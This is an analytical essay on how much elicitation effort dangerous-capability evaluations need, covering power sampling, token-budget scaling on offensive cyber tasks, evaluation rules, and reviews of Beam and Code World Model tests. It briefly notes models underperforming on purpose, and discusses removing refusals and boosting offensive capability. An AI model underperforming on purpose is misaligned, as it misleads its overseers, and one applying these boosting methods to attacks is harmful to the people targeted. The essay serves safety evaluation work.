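In cybersecurity, unlike in biology, success is usually obvious. An attacker who gets into an account or decrypts a file knows at once that the attempt worked. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed how someone could take advantage of this. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition, and it solved 58% in one attempt. With eight hours on a single high-end processor, costing less than $36, they raised its performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline.

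The best method had the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure instead of repeating the task unchanged. Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at similar tasks. Moderate training helped, but longer training made its solutions less varied, so it did worse over many attempts. Talwar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in mathematics. Mild sharpening, with an exponent of 1.5, increased the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, but strong sharpening reduced it. An attacker who can recognise success may therefore prefer a model that varies its approach over one that keeps giving its most likely answer.

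Evaluators can also let each attempt run longer. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security firm Irregular, newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10.

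AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

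McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Even that many tokens may therefore be too few to show what these models can do. The models received feedback on whether each answer they submitted was correct, which suits tasks where a real attacker would also know whether an attempt had worked.

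Newer results make OpenAI's 2025 cyber findings look dated. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In later tests by AISI, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. gpt-oss and o3 failed on different networks, but newer models can clearly sustain long attacks that models of that generation could not.

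More computation doesn't help with every kind of security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed finished attempts and counted any that cost more than $0.80 as failures. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive challenges, but didn't meaningfully improve results on defensive tasks. On offensive tasks, the extra money paid for more commands and more chances to recover from mistakes.

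Feedback explains much of the benefit from long attempts. When Liu and colleagues had o4-mini write programs for a real laboratory robot, it often used wrong names for equipment but consistently fixed these errors after seeing the error message once, and all three DNA assemblies then succeeded. No amount of resampling would have supplied the correct names as reliably as the error messages did. The model had done worse in simulation, possibly because it didn't always check its own work there.

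Power sampling in its current form is poorly suited to tasks like these. When Karan and Du's sampler rewrote text that included commands the model had already run, it would also have to restore the computer to its state before those commands. An attacker can do that with a copy of a program on their own machine, but not with a website that locks an account after several failed logins. The sampler would also have to exclude the computer's output from its likelihood calculation. Otherwise it would favour commands whose output is predictable, even when that output is a familiar error message.

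The amount of computation required is another obstacle. At the settings Karan and Du used for mathematics, a 100,000-token attempt would require generating about 130 million tokens, 1,300 times as many as ordinary generation. Using larger blocks or applying the sampler to each command separately would reduce this number. But a sampler applied to one command at a time cannot look ahead across the whole task, and OpenAI's closest equivalent, choosing among several proposed commands at each step, added little to gpt-oss's performance.

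## How much elicitation effort evaluations should make

Most rules on dangerous-capability testing in effect require developers to put as much effort into elicitation as a plausible attacker would. This standard is sensible, but it leaves open whether an evaluator has to try a method like power sampling, which takes little compute on short answers but a lot on long ones, and which many outside testers can't run at all.

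### What the rules require

The most specific official text is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The examples include prompt engineering, tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning and adapting test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering. Power sampling is one way to adapt test-time compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code with the practice of eight developers.

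The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A small model that fails at the elementary steps of a task might qualify, but a model close to a threshold would not. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

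METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known voluntary guidance. METR's (2024) example protocol covers risks from autonomous systems, but METR suggests its elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities. The guidelines set priorities for approximating an agent's full potential and recommend checks that the results are valid. METR describes them as a reasonable attempt to balance safety against cost. It has also published research on the "safety margin" that testers should add to account for later improvements to an agent.

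Company frameworks have become less specific about elicitation. Anthropic once had rules about using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, saying that specific methods go out of date. A 2025 policy let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no elicitation standard in its main text. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, and a public Risk Report every three to six months.

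If the old 1% rule referred to training compute, it would have allowed about five trillion tokens of elicitation for a model trained with 10^26 operations that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Testers would run out of staff time and good ideas long before they used that much compute, so dropping the 1% figure probably did little harm. The requirement to match adversaries was more valuable, because an outsider could use it to ask why a tester had left out a method that attackers have.

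OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026 the company added a separate document for Californian and European law, but it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting that framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

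OpenAI's model Astra shows why the amount of testing matters. The company first thought that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did. OpenAI found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the capability claim depends on what testers give the model.

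The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level, which amounts to a safety margin.

### What two audits found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), an audit by researchers at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company's elicitation matches the efforts of real threat actors. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. In risk analysis and evaluation, a company that adopted the best practice of every other company would score only 39%.

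These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. The audit also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, the wording matters legally, because Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can clearly break a commitment to a fixed token budget but hardly one to "significant effort", so the law gives companies a reason to avoid the detail that would make their elicitation checkable.

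Academic testing has more basic problems. The *Frontier Lag* audit identified 18,574 papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability, or about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, most papers don't state when the testing took place, so the auditors had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model covered by the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

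*Frontier Lag*'s findings on reporting are firmer. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on. This doesn't show that any particular conclusion was wrong, since an old model and a new one may fail at the same task. But if readers can't tell whether the model was reasoning, correcting its score by a few points to account for the sampler doesn't help them.

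### What power sampling costs

Karan and Du's sampler makes N revisions per block, each starting at a random position. On average, a revision therefore rewrites half of the answer so far, which is kB/2 tokens after block k. Over all T/B blocks of a T-token answer, this adds up to roughly N × T² / (4B) tokens. Dividing by T gives the multiplier, N × T / (4B).

With N = 10 and B = 192, the multiplier is 8.84 for a 679-token answer (the average length on MATH500) and 107 for an 8,192-token answer.

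This formula leaves out the first draft of each block and rounds down the sum. *Power-SMC* gives a fuller version, 1 + N(K + 1)/4, where K = T/B is the number of blocks. The difference matters mainly for short answers:

| Answer length (tokens) | Simple formula | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 679 | 8.8× | 12.3× |
| 3,072 | 40× | 43.5× |
| 8,192 | 107× | 110× |

A developer can easily afford power sampling. A test of 200 questions with 8,192-token answers would use about 175 million tokens, or $175 at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million. Time is a bigger problem, because each revision has to finish before the next starts. At 50 tokens per second, a single answer would take almost five hours, although a tester could run many questions in parallel.

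### Faster samplers

Power-SMC is faster than Karan and Du's method because it generates and prunes 64 candidate answers in parallel. Across four models and four tests, it took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long as standard sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Karan and Du's method. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, its memory use peaked at 18.4 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card, compared with 15.5 gigabytes for standard sampling.

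The "fast" method saves more time than computation. Its 64 candidates require about 64 times as many tokens as one answer, whatever the answer's length. By the simple formula, Karan and Du's sampler needs fewer tokens than that until answers reach about 4,900 tokens. Testers with their own hardware can run the candidates in parallel with little extra time, but those who pay by the token may find the "fast" method more expensive for short answers.

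Scalable Power Sampling, from Ji and colleagues, samples some possible continuations at each point instead of revising earlier text. It uses them to estimate how promising each candidate token is and adjusts the low-temperature probabilities accordingly. Ji and colleagues report that it takes less than a tenth as long as the original sampler. Guo and colleagues keep the revisions but skip blocks in which the model was never uncertain. One version of their method revises only the current block, so computation grows in proportion to length instead of with its square. It ran 3.5 to 8.5 times faster than the original on MATH500 and up to 12.6 times faster on HumanEval, with both running on the same software. Guo and colleagues' headline accuracy figures slightly overstate performance because they use the best of four settings for each test.

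*Power-SMC* includes a comparison of most of these methods for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500:

| Method | Score (%) | Time relative to standard | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 49.8 | 1.0× | Text output |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 62.8 | 1.2× | A temperature setting |
| Likeliest of 64 answers | 67.0 | Not reported | Token probabilities |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 70.6 | 28.3× | Token probabilities and continuation from a chosen prefix |
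| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8 | 2.5–3.5× | The same |
| Power-SMC | 71.5 | 1.6× | The same, and in practice the weights |
| GRPO | 74.0 | Training comes first | Weights, training data and a way to score answers |

Several of the scores exactly match those in earlier papers, so the table doesn't contain new measurements for every method. The 28.3× figure is well above Karan and Du's estimate, probably because this test used blocks of 64 tokens. With blocks that small, the fuller formula gives about 30 for a 679-token answer.

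Low temperature accounts for 13 of the roughly 21 points that the best samplers add, and it takes almost no effort. Prompting can add more than any sampler in the table. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, making a base model start its answer with "Okay" added 35 points. A tester with limited time should therefore vary the prompt and temperature before building a sampler. Next, they should try repeated attempts if an attacker could recognise a success, as in much of cybersecurity, and a majority vote if answers are short enough to compare.

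Unlike power sampling, fine-tuning takes extra compute only once, and the developer then samples normally. Karan and Du estimate that power sampling a set of problems takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO over the same number of problems, with eight answers to each. Real training runs are larger. One pass over the 7,500 training problems in MATH with 16 answers each produces 120,000 answers, about as much text as power sampling 13,600 test questions. Most dangerous-capability tests have a few hundred questions, so for short answers power sampling takes much less compute than training. With long answers, or many tests of the same model, this advantage shrinks or disappears.

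### Who can run it

To judge a revision, the tester needs the model's probability for each token in the old and new text. An interface that lists only the twenty or so most likely tokens would usually be enough, since raising probabilities to the fourth power makes the rest negligible. The tester must also be able to give the model a partial answer and have it continue from exactly that point.

Anyone with the weights can do both, but outside testers who work through a commercial chat service may not be able to do either, especially if the service hides the model's reasoning or doesn't let users write the start of its answer. They can still vary the prompt, or repeat the question and take the most common answer. Funders could pay for access to models, as *Frontier Lag* recommends, but ordinary paid access doesn't necessarily include token probabilities.

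Outside reviewers may have even less to work with. Under its policy, Anthropic gives external reviewers a nearly unredacted Risk Report and expects to answer follow-up questions, but it doesn't promise them access to the model. Reviewers are supposed to know how evaluations can mislead, and they comment on whether the report contains enough information, so they could notice that Anthropic hadn't tried a stronger sampler. Without that access, though, they couldn't find out what difference it would have made. The simplest remedy is for the developer to run the sampler and give reviewers the outputs. The developer could also offer approved testers a restricted interface with probabilities and prefix continuation, which would expose less than handing over the weights.

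### Whether fine-tuning makes sampling tests redundant

Evaluators have good reason to skip power sampling and put their effort into fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually raises scores more than sampling does, and it can teach a model to reproduce most of what a sampler finds. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune too, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss. If a developer has already fine-tuned the model competently, a sampler will probably add a few points at most.

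But many evaluations involve no fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* describes the most common kind of academic capability study as an "off-the-shelf" test of a named model. Outside testers often can't train a closed model, and those who can may lack suitable data. This is a particular problem in biology, where good examples are hazardous and checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory. If these testers don't use a better sampler, they usually run the model at its default settings.

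Fine-tuning can also fail unnoticed. Karan and Du's GRPO run made Phi-3.5-mini-instruct worse at programming. A tester who used only the trained model to estimate the worst case would have set the estimate far too low. Power sampling from the original model would have exposed the mistake by scoring far higher. Developers who fine-tune can therefore still use a sampler as a low-effort check. If the original model with a sampler beats the trained model, the training run isn't a credible worst case.

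An evaluation that leaves out sequence-level sampling could underestimate the score of a base model, or one with light post-training, by several points. The evidence so far doesn't justify making such sampling a standard requirement for heavily trained reasoning models, where the same compute would probably achieve more through longer attempts and better tools.

### A protocol

No current rule prescribes a procedure for this, but the evidence supports something like the following.

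Testers should start with the checkpoint people will use, in a version that doesn't refuse. If outsiders will get the weights, testers should also test the base checkpoint. A developer can also test the base checkpoint for early warning. If it comes close to a threshold with a sampler alone, the finished model will very likely cross that threshold, because post-training usually adds at least as much capability as the sampler does.

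For a fair comparison, evaluations should test every sampler against greedy decoding, temperature 1, the developer's recommended temperature and a low temperature such as 0.25, all with the same prompts, length limit and rules for reading answers. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9% on HumanEval in Karan and Du's paper and 64.0% in *Power-SMC*. *Power-SMC* compares its own sampler's 78.1% with 56.1% for GRPO, the same GRPO score that Karan and Du report. The GRPO model thus appears to do worse than the base model's 64.0%, which suggests that the two scores come from different set-ups. The sampler's true advantage over GRPO on HumanEval could be much smaller than 22 points.

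The sampler's settings also affect the score. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC scored 76.2% on MATH500 when it raised the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens, 74.0% when it applied the full exponent from the start, and 72.6% when it never dropped or copied candidates. On HumanEval, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 46.8% to 40.8% with low temperature and to 45.7% with Karan and Du's sampler, but rose to 50.6% with Power-SMC. Testers should therefore try at least one mild exponent, such as 1.5 or 2, as well as the usual 4, and choose between them on practice questions, because choosing on the test itself would inflate the score.

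The elicitation budget should match what a plausible attacker could spend, so $1 per task is too little if an attacker could spend $100. Measuring the score at several budgets is useful, for example at 1, 8 and 64 times the tokens of an ordinary answer. Majority voting and repeated attempts should get the same totals, since a sampler may otherwise look good only because it used more computation. For tasks with many commands, most of the budget should go to longer attempts, where the gains have been largest.

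A tester can stop elicitation as soon as a valid score crosses the threshold, because a lower bound is enough to show that the model has the capability. If the score stays below the threshold, it is reasonable to stop after two successive doublings of the budget have produced no gain larger than the measurement error. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the tester should report that it had not levelled off. A flat curve would be misleading if the model were underperforming on purpose.

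Small tests can't support this kind of decision. Suppose that on a 200-question test, a new sampler corrects 20 wrong answers but gets 10 questions wrong that were previously right. The net gain of five percentage points is only about 1.8 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like this at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 460 questions. Many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller, so a finding of "no significant improvement" will often be weak evidence that a new sampler doesn't help.

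A useful report would include:

- the exact checkpoint, the date, and whether refusals and reasoning were on or off
- the prompts, tools, length limit and rules for reading answers
- the temperature, and for a power sampler the exponent, block size and number of revisions or candidates
- the score at each budget, with its error and the total number of tokens
- the share of answers that were unfinished, repetitive or refused
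- every method the testers tried, including those that didn't help

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist with a similar purpose, which journals could enforce. The last item in the list above is especially important, because readers can trust a low score more if they know that testers tried five methods and that four made no difference.

### How large a margin to leave

Even a careful test can't include methods that nobody has invented yet, so testers need to leave a margin for them. Power sampling gives a rough idea of how much difference a new method can make. Testing Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 at temperature 1 would have given a score 21 to 32 points below what power samplers later reached. Also trying a low temperature would have reduced that gap to five to eight points. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the gap was about four points even without a low-temperature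 baseline. Better testing at the outset therefore reduces the margin needed.

One simple rule is to act as if a model has reached a threshold when its best score, plus two standard errors, plus a margin for untried methods, reaches that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60%, the best score on 200 questions is 48%, and the margin is eight points. Two standard errors add about seven points, bringing the total to 63%, so the developer should apply the stronger safeguards. With the same score on 800 questions, the standard error would halve and the total would be about 59.5%. In that case, a developer who wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards would do better to add questions than to argue about the margin.

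Eight points is only a starting figure, because it comes from small models and a mathematics test that some of them had partly memorised. The next elicitation method could raise scores by much more, as the prompt cue that added 35 points did. Testers could refine the figure by applying each new method to a fixed set of older models and recording how much their scores rise. After a few years they would have a distribution of gains for each kind of task, and could choose a margin that would have covered, say, nine out of ten of those gains.

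Evaluators shouldn't simply add up the possible gains from every setting, because aspects of a test interact and can compensate for one another, as *Frontier Lag* points out. The paper illustrates how small losses could compound by calculating that a test recovers only 63% of what is possible if each of nine aspects recovers 95%, but this calculation assumes that the aspects are independent.

The margin also has to cover improvements made before the next test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, or sooner if effective compute had grown enough. A company that hosts its own model can use such a schedule because it can add safeguards when a new method raises the score. For long cyber tasks, it can estimate part of the margin from falling prices. If success rises by about five points with each doubling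 of the token budget, as in AISI's example, and the price of tokens falls by three quarters before the next test, an attacker spending the same amount can double the token budget twice and gain about ten points. A developer that publishes the weights can't count on being able to correct a mistake after a later test, so its margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use the model.

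## What it changes in risk estimates for open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the risk that power sampling adds depends on which weights they are, who is trying to misuse them, and how strong the existing alternatives are.

### Tuned weights, base weights or both

If a developer publishes only tuned weights, the released model's score is a poor guide to the worst case, because people with the weights can train away its refusals. The score after malicious fine-tuning, with good tools and a realistic number of attempts, is a better guide. Power sampling would probably change that score little, because post-training has usually done most of the sharpening already.

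An ordinary test can be much less accurate for base weights. Power-SMC raised the untuned Qwen2.5-7B almost 32 points above its score at temperature 1. A skilled group could raise capability further by post-training the base model itself. The developer usually has a fair idea of what that would achieve, because it has trained a tuned version. The sampler's score is more useful for estimating what people who can't do such training could get from the model, which a test at temperature 1 could greatly underestimate.

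If a developer publishes both base and tuned weights, the estimate should use whichever model scores higher once attackers have done what they can with it. That will usually be the tuned model with its refusals removed, so adding the base weights may not raise the estimate. But attackers could also combine the two. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a base model recovered about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME when about one token in 25 came from its trained counterpart. Someone with both sets of weights could run that procedure without training anything. Nobody seems to have tried it on harmful requests, where the tokens from a safety-tuned model might begin a refusal.

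### What an attacker could extract

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging open-weight models near the frontier of capability by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through fine-tuning. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published the framework in November 2026.

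Under this approach, an open-weight model can cross a risk threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because nobody can screen its users or monitor what they do. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can fully release green-zone models, whose risk stays acceptable even if someone removes the refusals or fine-tunes them for harm. Developers should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models and suspend the release of red-zone models. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 by first having vetted security partners test it, then widening access, and finally releasing the weights.

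The framework also distinguishes four tiers of actor. The last column of this table is inferred from the sampling results and is not part of the framework.

| Tier | What these actors can do | What power sampling offers them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models in existing software and copy published jailbreaks | Nothing until someone packages the sampler or shares a sharpened model |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public tools | A gain that requires no training data |
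| Professional teams | Fully fine-tune models and build agents around them | A few points at most, mainly on base models |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing power | Very little, since they can do their own post-training |

Power sampling needs no training data or reward, only public code and enough hardware to run the model. Running a very large model takes much less memory than fully fine-tuning it. Reflection's Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 250 gigabytes in the 4-bit format that Reflection publishes. That fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. Full fine-tuning with a standard method takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or eight terabytes. Lighter fine-tuning methods need far less, so power sampling's advantage over fine-tuning matters most to people who have the hardware but no suitable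 data.

The tiers also affect one another. As Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An estimate for the lowest tier therefore has to include whatever people in the higher tiers are likely to share.

The framework's list of what worst-case tests should cover includes fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging and backdoors, but not better sampling. Its triggers for retesting include changes to training data, post-training, architecture, tools or release mode, but not the publication of a new elicitation method. A retest couldn't recall the weights, but it would help the developer decide whether to be more careful with the next release. Tse and colleagues also say simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract, but a fine-tuning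 run shows only what one team managed to get, so it raises the lower bound.

### Sharing a sharpened model

Power sampling normally has to run again for every question, which makes it less appealing to people with little hardware. *Sharpen Without Search*, from October 2026, describes how to train most of its effect into the model. The model writes 16 answers to each training question. A program uses a frozen copy of the original model to weight and prune these answers as Power-SMC does, then trains the model to make the highest-weighted ones more likely.

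The method needs questions but no correct answers, verifier or reward model. The main run took 300 steps with two questions each and generated 9,600 answers in total. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 at temperature 1 from 50.25% to 73.25%.

Most of that gain was already available without training. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raised the original model's score to 70.1%. The trained model scored 78.5% at that temperature, so training added 8.4 points. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the trained model scored 84.0% at temperature 1 and the original scored 82.0% at its better temperature, a difference smaller than the measurement error. Many users never change the default settings, and those who download a sharpened model will still get the full improvement over the original at those settings.

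One person can therefore do the extra computation once and release the trained weights for others to use. Sampling with 16 candidates generates 15 more answers per question than ordinary use, so generating the 9,600 training answers takes as much compute as the extra sampling for about 640 questions. The break-even point is higher than that because training also involves scoring the answers and updating the weights, but the users of a popular model would together pass it quickly.

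Not needing an answer key may matter more than the savings, especially in biology, where answers are slow to check. Someone using this method would need only a list of questions, perhaps not even from the right field. Training on mathematics alone raised scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval by 3.5 to 5.3 points for four models, although for one of them the interval included zero at one of its two settings. At this small scale, the method also did about as well as GRPO with correct answers. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.75 points higher on MATH500 with the new method than with GRPO, a difference of between one and two standard errors. GRPO had learned nothing from 39% of its groups of answers because every answer in those groups earned the same reward.

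No one has shown that any of this works on hazardous tasks. The method trains a model to give its own most likely answers more often, so in a field where those answers are wrong, the model would give bad advice more consistently.

### How Reflection tested Beam

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in four areas: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this means Beam does not materially help attackers over defenders, or expand the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. The biology results come from comparing Beam with 12 other models, all at their recommended sampling settings and with three attempts per question.

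The safety evaluations include neither a base checkpoint of Beam nor a version fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The missing fine-tuning test is the more serious omission, because Reflection's list of released weights doesn't include a base checkpoint, and Reflection names fine-tuning as an intended use of Beam.

Refusals seem to have had little effect on Beam's scores on the knowledge tests. On World-Class Biology, a set of hard research questions, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving out the refusals raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. On a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, although four others scored within about a point of it.

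They may have mattered more in a trial with novices. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten with Beam and ten with the open-weight model Kimi K3. Beam users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi users 6.6. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

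But on a separate benchmark, Beam refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm. The low scores in the trial may therefore reflect Beam's refusals as well as its ability. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that a few harmful training examples can undo safety training, so the trial doesn't show what novices could do with a copy with its safety training undone.

It is also unclear whether a better sampler would have raised Beam's scores. Beam had generated over 100 million attempts during reinforcement learning, and models trained that heavily usually gain little from further sharpening. But its results on disguising DNA sequences from screening software suggest some ability that it doesn't show reliably. Beam averaged 27.9% on this task, ranking eleventh of 13. When only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted, it scored 51.6% and ranked fifth.

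A gap like that can be a sign that sharpening would help, but here sharpening might have hurt. Beam often chose approaches that the scoring rubric didn't cover. If those were the model's likeliest plans, power sampling would have made it choose them more often. The ranking is also uncertain because the test had only ten sequences.

For chemistry, Reflection gave each model multiple-choice questions and counted the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer. This score does not depend on the sampler. Raising the four probabilities to the same power leaves their order unchanged, so power sampling over the letters would not have raised Beam's 62.4%. Letting the model reason before answering might still have raised the score.

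The evidence for cyber offence has similar limits. Reflection acknowledges that better supporting software could materially improve Beam's results. The outside evaluator, Irregular, confined its conclusion to the model "in its tested form". These tests make the "Limited" rating plausible for Beam as released, but support it less well for what someone could turn Beam into.

### How Meta tested Code World Model

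Meta's *CWM* (2025) introduces Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model. In September 2025, Meta published checkpoints from before supervised fine-tuning, after it, and after reinforcement learning. The earliest is a base model in the loose sense common in this literature, but its training already included many recorded interactions with Python and with isolated computer environments. It may therefore be unusually good at operating a computer for a model with no safety tuning.

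Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results only for the final checkpoint. Meta compared this checkpoint with three other open-weight models, found it generally equal or weaker, and concluded that releasing it would not add to existing frontier risks.

Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to include such tests in future. The assumption rules out the upper tiers of actor, but not someone who downloads another person's fine-tuned copy or runs public code for power sampling, which takes less expertise than training a model.

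Different assumptions about the attacker call for different tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that four described no threat actor for either weapons or cyber risks. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred would better match the time and money an attacker has.

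Meta allowed ten attempts of 15 minutes each at its hacking challenges. That might be as many as an impatient amateur would make, but someone practising offline could easily make a hundred and find solutions that ten attempts usually miss.

Meta also ran Code World Model at temperature 1 but used temperature 0 for Llama 4 Maverick on the knowledge tests and 0.7 for Qwen3-Coder, following each developer's recommendations. Two of the comparison models therefore had some token-level sharpening that Code World Model lacked. This probably has a small effect on a tuned model, but some of the differences between models were also small. On text-only virology questions, for example, Code World Model scored 23.8% and Qwen3-Coder 25.7%.

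The choice of system prompt mattered about as much. Meta tried six system prompts on Code World Model for its biology tests. On one set of molecular biology questions, the model scored 28.9% with the default prompt and 32.3% with none. Meta used no system prompt in the final text-only tests, which helped Code World Model and so made the comparison more cautious.

A better sampler probably would not change Meta's overall conclusion. Code World Model trailed by more than a few points on several tests, and none of the four models fully compromised any of ten practice machines. The untested early checkpoint is probably not very dangerous either. The final model refused almost none of the biology and chemistry questions, so a version without safety tuning could have refused only slightly fewer. That version would also have lacked the later reasoning training. These are inferences, though, and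 Meta could have checked them by running the same questions on a checkpoint it already had.

### Comparing a new model with existing ones

Reflection and Meta both relied on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. With C(b) again standing for the best score within an elicitation budget b, the added capability is

M(b) = C_new(b) − C_old(b)

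where "old" means the strongest model already available to the same actor.

Testers comparing a new model with an old one have only a measured score for each, and each score is a lower bound on what that model can do. A single lower bound can prove that a capability exists, but the difference between two is much weaker evidence because it can be too low if testers underestimated the new model, or too high if they underestimated the old one.

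Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its new model leads the best existing one by more than five points. With ordinary sampling, the existing model scores 45% and the new one 43%. Strong elicitation adds four points to the existing model, which has had heavy post-training, and 14 points to the new one, which has not.

| Who gets strong elicitation | Existing model | New model | New model's lead |
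|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45 | 43 | −2 |
| Only the existing model | 49 | 43 | −6 |
| Only the new model | 45 | 57 | +12 |
| Both | 49 | 57 | +8 |

The new model's true lead is eight points. If a developer used strong elicitation only on the existing model, the new model would appear to be six points behind, and the developer would leave out the safeguards. Using strong elicitation only on the new model would lead to the right decision in this case but could cause a false alarm in others. For example, if strong elicitation had brought the new model to 51%, its true lead would be two points but would appear to be six.

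A fair comparison tests each model with the best methods available to the assumed attacker, even if that means different settings for each. Using the same ordinary settings for both isn't enough, as the first row shows. On MATH500, the untuned Qwen2.5-7B trailed the tuned version by 34 points at ordinary settings, but by six when both used Power-SMC.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was cautious because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harm, which probably overstated the risk the release would add. Reflection and Meta did not fine-tune any model this way. Their comparisons are fair only if fine-tuning would have helped all the models about equally, which nobody has checked.

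Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable. If a rule lets each new model score five points higher than the last, six releases can add 30 points without breaking it. Better elicitation speeds this up when it reveals more capability in each new model than in the one before. Comparing new models against a fixed set of older ones, retested with current methods, would show the total increase.

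### Whether worst-case training already covers it

A developer that has fine-tuned its model for the worst case has little reason to add power sampling, as long as the fine-tuned model stays well below the threshold.

But neither Reflection nor Meta reports such a test, and a poor training run could fall short of what attackers achieve later. The test also covers a base checkpoint only if the tuned model is stronger on the dangerous task. That is usually a safe assumption in mathematics, where post-training directly targets reasoning, but it is less safe in hazardous biology, where a developer may have tried to suppress the relevant knowledge during post-training.

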